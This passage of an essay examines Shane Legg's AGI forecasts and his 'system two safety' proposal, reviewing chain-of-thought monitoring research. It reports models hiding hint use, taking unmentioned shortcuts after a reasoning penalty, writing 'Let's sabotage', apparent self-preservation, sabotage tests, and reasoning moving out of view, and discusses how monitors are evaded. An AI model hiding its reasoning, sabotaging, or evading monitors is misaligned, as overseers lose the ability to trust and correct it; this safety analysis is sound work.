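METR's "time horizon", the best-known measure of progress in 2026, doesn't directly test either ability. It estimates the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that pace, models would reach a working month, about 160 hours, in roughly nine months. But most of the tasks involve software, and a model that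 can finish a three-day programming job may still be unable to learn a new role over a year.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents do substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole rather than by an automatic check.

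Judgement is another weak point. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Most people couldn't design an AI evaluation either, so this failure doesn't count against minimal AGI. Experiments in which AI managers run a real café and shop are closer to what Legg had in mind, because the managers must deal with staff, suppliers and paperwork over time. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* discusses these experiments and concludes that models still struggle with complex, real-world tasks.

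### Whether the levels arrive in order

Since then, AI has done things that Legg included in his description of full AGI. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions. OpenAI released the proof in October 2026. In November, AI systems helped to produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). Yet that same month Legg was still forecasting that minimal AGI would arrive in the future.

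This is consistent because full AGI requires every ability that minimal AGI requires, so no system can reach full AGI before minimal AGI. The individual abilities can still arrive in any order. A system that can prove a great theorem but can't learn an office job meets neither definition.

Progress in mathematics weakens Legg's reason for expecting a gap of three to six years. He thought developers might master typical cognition without knowing how to produce exceptional feats, but in mathematics, models achieved exceptional feats while still failing at some ordinary tasks. If other fields follow this pattern, models will already have many of the abilities full AGI requires by the time developers fix the last ordinary failure, and the gap could be much shorter. However, mathematics may be a special case because computers can check proofs and so give models clear feedback in training. VentureBeat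 also notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

The order in which an AI gains abilities also matters for safety. Fry asked Legg about an AI that becomes good at chemical engineering before ethics, an example from the paper by Morris and colleagues. Legg answered that a single scale of ability hides such combinations, and that society needs to know where a system is strong and where it is fragile.

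### Work and universities

Legg's most specific economic forecast was that, in a few years, 20 software engineers with advanced AI tools might do work that used to need 100. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models. The comparison with Legg's forecast is loose because these are mostly research tasks, but the results suggest rapid progress towards his figure, with a good way still to go.

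Fry spoke of the other 80 engineers as no longer needed. That would be true only if demand for software stayed the same, but companies may order more software if it becomes cheaper. Legg did expect disruption, particularly in jobs that people can do entirely online from a laptop. He thought plumbers were safer, because robots would take longer to match their skill and longer still to match their price. He thought some online work would also survive because customers care who does it, as with influencers. He doubted that, in the longer run, people could keep exchanging their labour for a share of what the economy produces. He expected plenty of goods and services, so the main problem would be distributing them.

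Legg had told the vice-chancellors of the Russell Group, an association of leading British universities, that AGI was about ten years away at most and that every faculty and department should consider what it meant for their subject. Law, economics and medicine all deal with activities that depend on human intelligence, so cheap machine intelligence could change any of them. He found that many experts weren't taking AGI seriously, often because they had last tried an AI model a year earlier or liked to think their field was too deep for a machine. He thought much of the general public had a better sense of what AI could do.

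### How people received the forecast

Most of the written response to the episode seems to have been straightforward reporting. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* described the levels, dates and test accurately but didn't assess them. Fry was more approving and told listeners that Legg "had a habit of being right in the past".

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that we were now in the AGI era, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia agreed. Legg told the *Financial Times* that this was premature. In his view, Astra didn't meet even OpenAI's definition, which concerns most economically valuable work. Under his own definition, a single ordinary task that Astra couldn't do would be enough to show that it wasn't AGI.

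People who expected fast AI progress have recently been closer to right. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The public's poor forecasts seem to conflict with Legg's praise for its understanding of AI, but he was comparing the public with experts in fields such as law, and talking about what AI could already do.

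*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argued that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. Naam compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's results with data from inside two AI companies, both at an 80% success rate. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If he is right, the trends that make 2028 look plausible are weak evidence about the messy tasks on which Legg's test depends. However, if horizons double every 3.6 months, a 41-fold gap amounts to only about 19 months of progress. Naam's stronger point is that the gap has been growing, because the internal horizons have lengthened more slowly than the extrapolations predicted.

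Some sceptics object more deeply, to the definition itself. They hold that general intelligence is the ability to learn quickly from little experience, and that even a large stock of impressive skills is no substitute. On this view, a model could pass thousands of tasks without being generally intelligent, because its developers had trained it on millions of similar examples. Legg can reply that learning is something people typically do, so testers can include it, for instance by teaching the system a card game they have just invented. Morris and colleagues likewise treated the ability to learn new skills as essential to generality. Legg's reply works for a card game, but his own example of continual learning was a new job, and a team with only a month or two for testing can't find out whether a system would still be improving after a year.

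## What Legg said in 2025 about keeping AGI safe

Later in the December 2025 interview, Fry turned to whether AGI would behave ethically. Legg's answer centred on an idea he calls system two safety, in which an AI reasons explicitly about the ethics of its choices and people can monitor that reasoning. He said that getting an AI to understand ethics and apply it reliably was a very important, unsolved problem.

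### How system two safety works

The name comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, instinctive thinking (system one) and slow, deliberate thinking (system two). In Google DeepMind's episode, Legg said that gut instinct often isn't enough when a person faces a hard ethical choice, and that the person needs to sit down and work through it. For an AI model, the procedure he described has five steps:

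1. The model describes the situation, including its complications.
2. It lists the actions it could take.
3. It predicts the likely consequences of each action.
4. It weighs the actions and consequences against a set of norms.
5. It uses this analysis to decide what to do.

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. Legg treats system two safety as a form of chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people can read this text, or have another AI system read it, and step in if something looks wrong.

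Legg gave the example of lying to dangerous people to protect someone they are looking for. A model that only follows the rule "don't lie" would give the person up, but one that reasons could infer that the truth would probably get the person killed. Its norms rank a life above honesty in a case like this, so it would lie.

The example is also a good argument for making the model's reasoning readable. A model that lies to protect someone looks the same from the outside as one that lies for its own ends. Once designers let a model depart from simple rules, they can't judge it by its behaviour alone, and they depend on its reasoning to find out why it acted as it did.

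### What the proposal needs

Legg made three claims for this approach. The most modest is that explicit reasoning improves ethical choices. This requires the model to understand the situation, predict consequences fairly well, start from norms that people would endorse, and reason before it decides. People often decide first and look for reasons afterwards, and a model could do the same.

He also said that such a system "should, in principle, actually become more ethical than people", because it could apply its norms more consistently and perhaps reason about its choices at a superhuman level. Consistency only helps if the norms are right, because a model with a mistaken norm makes the same mistake in every conversation, whereas people with different views make different mistakes. If a model's ethical judgement does surpass that of its overseers, they face the problem of scalable oversight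 again, because they can't easily tell who is wrong when they and the model disagree.

Legg's most important claim for safety is that people could check an AI's intentions. He compared someone who hurts you on purpose with someone who bumps into you by accident. People might accept some harm from an AI that did its best in a tricky situation, but they would see intended harm very differently. To check intentions, developers have to confirm that the AI's written reasoning is "an accurate reflection of what it's really trying to do". Testing a model's answers to ethical questions isn't enough, because the answers could be excellent even if the written reasoning is inaccurate.

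### Fry's objections

Fry doubted that a machine could be grounded in human ethics if it doesn't live in the world as people do. Legg replied that there isn't one human ethics, since norms differ between people, cultures and regions, and that an AI will have to be very good at recognising this. He thought models had already learned quite a lot about these differences, because their training data comes from all around the world.

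As in the off-switch game with two people, knowing what each person wants doesn't settle whose wishes should count. For example, a father might ask an AI to help him read his adult daughter's messages because he thinks it is his duty, while she would consider it spying. Legg spoke of "ethics and morals that we want it to adhere to" but didn't say whom he meant by "we."

Legg said that models are grounded in human life indirectly, because people produced much of their data. He expected this connection to grow closer as AI systems act as agents, move into robots and learn from experience. This should make them better at predicting consequences, but it also makes safety harder to establish, because a model that keeps learning after release can drift from the one its developers tested.

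Fry also asked how to make sure an AI reasons in the right direction. She said that saving as many lives as possible works quite well as a rule for driverless cars, but in medicine you can't sacrifice one healthy patient to save five others. Legg replied that the space of possible actions is so large that "100% reliability is not a thing", and that no honest surgeon would call an operation 100% safe either.

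Legg is right that perfection is the wrong standard, but his comparison with surgery is generous to AI. A surgeon can estimate the risk from earlier operations, and the patient has agreed to it. Nobody has such records for a new kind of AI, and its mistakes can hurt people who never chose to use it. A model that made a billion ethical decisions a day and got 99.99% of them right would still get 100,000 wrong every day. Legg also didn't explain how a model would learn that a rule is acceptable on the road but not in a hospital. He talked instead about how to catch failures.

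### Testing, monitoring and withdrawal

Legg said that before releasing a model, the lab runs a growing set of tests in risky areas, for instance to see whether anyone can trick the model into helping with a bioweapon or hacking. The lab then matches its precautions to the abilities it finds, which is the approach of the Frontier Safety Framework, and may decide not to release the model. After release, it monitors the model and may withdraw it if the failures exceed what the lab considers acceptable. Legg also wants to use interpretability, which means examining a model's internal workings to find out why it behaves as it does.

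These methods make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Monitoring can catch rare failures that the tests missed, and interpretability could show when a model's written reasoning is misleading.

Legg gave another reason for his interest in system two safety. If global competition means that "we can't stop the development towards superintelligence", he said, people need to think hard about how to make a superintelligence "super ethical". He hoped that a system that applied its intelligence to ethical decisions as well as to its goals would become more ethical as it became more capable. That would be a big advantage over safeguards that people have to rebuild for every new model. But Legg is a senior scientist at one of the companies in this competition, and Fry didn't ask whether Google could help slow it down.

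### Whether people can trust written reasoning

Researchers can investigate whether the written reasoning is accurate, as Legg's condition requires. Five months before the episode, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) set out the case for monitoring that reasoning. Its 41 authors, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, included Legg and Dragan.

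They gave two reasons why the text may be informative. First, a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, can do only a limited number of reasoning steps in sequence before it produces the next piece of text. To reason for longer, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as most people need paper for long multiplication. A model planning something elaborate would therefore have to write some of its reasoning in the text. Second, models often think out loud even when they don't need to, and misbehaving models have written things as plain as "Let's sabotage".

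Korbak and colleagues called this opportunity fragile because training that rewards only correct answers could make the text drift from readable English. Training on the text itself could make it less reliable evidence of how the model decides, and new designs might let models reason at length without writing anything. They recommended that developers measure how well people can monitor each model, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release it.

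Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) gives a reason for caution. The researchers added hints to test questions and examined cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. In the other cases, the models argued for the answer without mentioning the hint.

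Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argued more generally that written reasoning can mislead, and that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, co-authored both this paper and the one by Korbak and colleagues, which came out the same month. The two positions are compatible, because a monitor can raise a useful alarm even if the text doesn't fully explain the model's decision. Legg's proposal requires more than that, though, because he wants to use the reasoning to judge intentions.

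Rohin Shah and his Google DeepMind colleague Sebastian Farquhar are more optimistic. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) accepted that written reasoning is frequently unfaithful, but said this tends to happen on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need the text to reach its answer. Taking a hint is one such task. On tasks that require a lot of reasoning, the model uses the text to reach its answer, and in their team's experiments, models struggled to evade monitors on those tasks.

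An ethical choice could be either kind of task. Planning a long deception might take a lot of reasoning, but deciding to tell a lie takes very little. A model could choose an action immediately and then write a respectable ethical analysis of it. So the argument from necessity is a better reason to expect written reasoning to reveal elaborate plots than to expect it to reveal an AI's motives in everyday moral decisions. Researchers can check particular cases by altering the written reasoning and seeing whether the decision changes.

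Google has since published an example of how easily developers can lose this information. In October 2026, Dragan and Popa described a training run in which the company accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone judging the training by the written reasoning would have been too optimistic. Google cites this as a reason it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

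The result points to a difficulty for system two safety. Legg wants to make a model's ethical reasoning "really, really tight", and the obvious way is to grade the reasoning and reward the model when it is good. But grading also trains the model to write what its graders like, so its written reasoning could become excellent while developers understand less about why it acts as it does.

Developers may be able to teach the norms without scoring the model's reasoning. Shah and Farquhar's colleagues have explored training models on artificial documents designed to instil good principles. Korbak and colleagues also did not rule out some direct training on the reasoning, if it greatly improved a model's alignment and made monitoring only slightly worse.

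### Knowing ethics and acting on it

An AI can also know what is ethical without being motivated by it. Rob Bensinger raised this objection in a 2013 LessWrong essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. He argued that a superintelligent machine could work out what people value, but would act on that knowledge only if its makers had managed to give it the right goals. In her 2024 talk, Dragan made a related point about models that know what people want.

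Neither of them was responding to system two safety as Legg described it to Fry, but the objection also applies to it. Training could produce a model that writes admirable ethical analyses because they earned it reward, and that drops them when something else would earn more. Superhuman ethical reasoning would then make the model better at justifying itself without making it more ethical.

Legg's proposal partly answers this. If a model chooses its actions based on the analysis, then better analysis leads to better choices, and it matters less whether the model cares about ethics in some deeper sense. Developers would need evidence that the analysis determines the model's actions even when the ethical action conflicts with a goal the model has learnt to pursue. This is partly why Legg wants interpretability as well as readable reasoning. But he didn't tell Fry how to give a model the right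 motives, so as it stands, system two safety is more convincing as a way to detect bad motives than to create good ones.

Google DeepMind also looks for bad motives in what models do. Its researchers put models in situations based on real use where sabotage is possible, and see whether the models attempt it. Shah and Farquhar think these tests may catch early schemers but probably not very competent ones.

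### Monitoring and the DeepMind Institute in 2026

AI companies had started to take up the idea of monitoring models' reasoning by the time of Legg's episode. Korbak said in a November 2025 talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently discussed it in the reports they publish with new models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, recommended developing standards to measure monitorability in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), and warned that technical and commercial pressures could end it.

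Fry returned to the subject on 10 July 2026 in "Understanding the inner thoughts of AI", an episode with Neel Nanda, who leads the lab's work on interpreting language models. According to Moon FM's timecodes, they spent about ten minutes on chain-of-thought monitoring and nearly fourteen on auditing models for safety. Nanda had told Wiblin in 2025 that being able to monitor a model's reasoning was "so convenient, yet it is also very fragile".

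Interpretability could help to establish whether a model's written reasoning is honest, but Nanda's team has had mixed results. Shah and Farquhar reported that the team had concentrated on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret. The results on practical tasks were mostly negative, and the team moved most of its effort elsewhere. It had more success with probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity and now help to prevent misuse of Gemini. The team also investigates suspicious behaviour. When one model seemed to be trying to preserve itself, the researchers found that ambiguous instructions explained it. Legg had this kind of judgement about intentions in mind, though here it took a team of specialists to make it.

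The issue reached the news in September, when safety researchers said that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appeared to do less of its reasoning in visible text, according to Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the 2025 paper with Legg and Dragan, warned against a race toward models whose reasoning can't be monitored. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that Sydney Von Arx, who founded the nonprofit Nightingale, considered the loss of insight "an even bigger deal" than the break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI replied that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that nobody had intended this. The 2025 paper had warned that ordinary training decisions could cause such an accidental loss.

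Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute less than two weeks later, on 16 September. The institute publishes essays about a world with AGI. Legg is its managing editor and directs it with Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive. Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, described its aims as making complex research accessible to the public and highlighting diverse perspectives.

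One of the first essays was *The case for reasoning transparency*, by Shah and Dragan. Its summary on the DeepMind Institute's site describes the chain of thought as a window through which people can watch for scheming and deception, and ends: "We must strive to keep that window open." According to 凤凰网科技, Shah and Dragan saw a worrying decline in transparency in Astra. They argued that competition could weaken companies' incentive to improve transparency and that regulation could help. They also thought companies could keep building more capable models, as long as they designed them to stay transparent.

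Two Google researchers have an obvious interest in criticising an OpenAI model, although the institute's essays don't represent Google's official view. But their argument also applies to Google, and within a month Dragan had published the result of Google's own mistaken penalty. Some regulation already exists. According to Constantin, the EU's code of practice turns the 2025 paper's request for reporting into a filing to the AI Office. In November, *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) connected the issue to legal accountability, which suffers if nobody can monitor what an AI system is doing.

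At the institute's launch, Legg told the *Financial Times* that AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had just called for companies to slow, but not pause, releases of their most advanced models. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Legg called this "interesting directionally" and "worth considering", but thought that people still had to discuss seriously how to do it. On the podcast, he had suggested that competition might make superintelligence unstoppable. Slower releases wouldn't stop it either, but they could give researchers more time to find out whether methods such as system two safety work. Legg's warning about capabilities outrunning controls is hard to apply until someone can say how much safety a given level of capability requires.

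Google DeepMind is also preparing for models whose reasoning people can't read. Shah and Farquhar expect that their team would then rely mainly on AI control, the approach Redwood Research works on. In an interview transcript posted on LessWrong as *rohin shah on agi safety*, Shah said the team often plans for a period of three months to five years. Legg proposed system two safety as a way to make superintelligence ethical, but superintelligence may arrive after that period, in systems that no longer reason in readable text.
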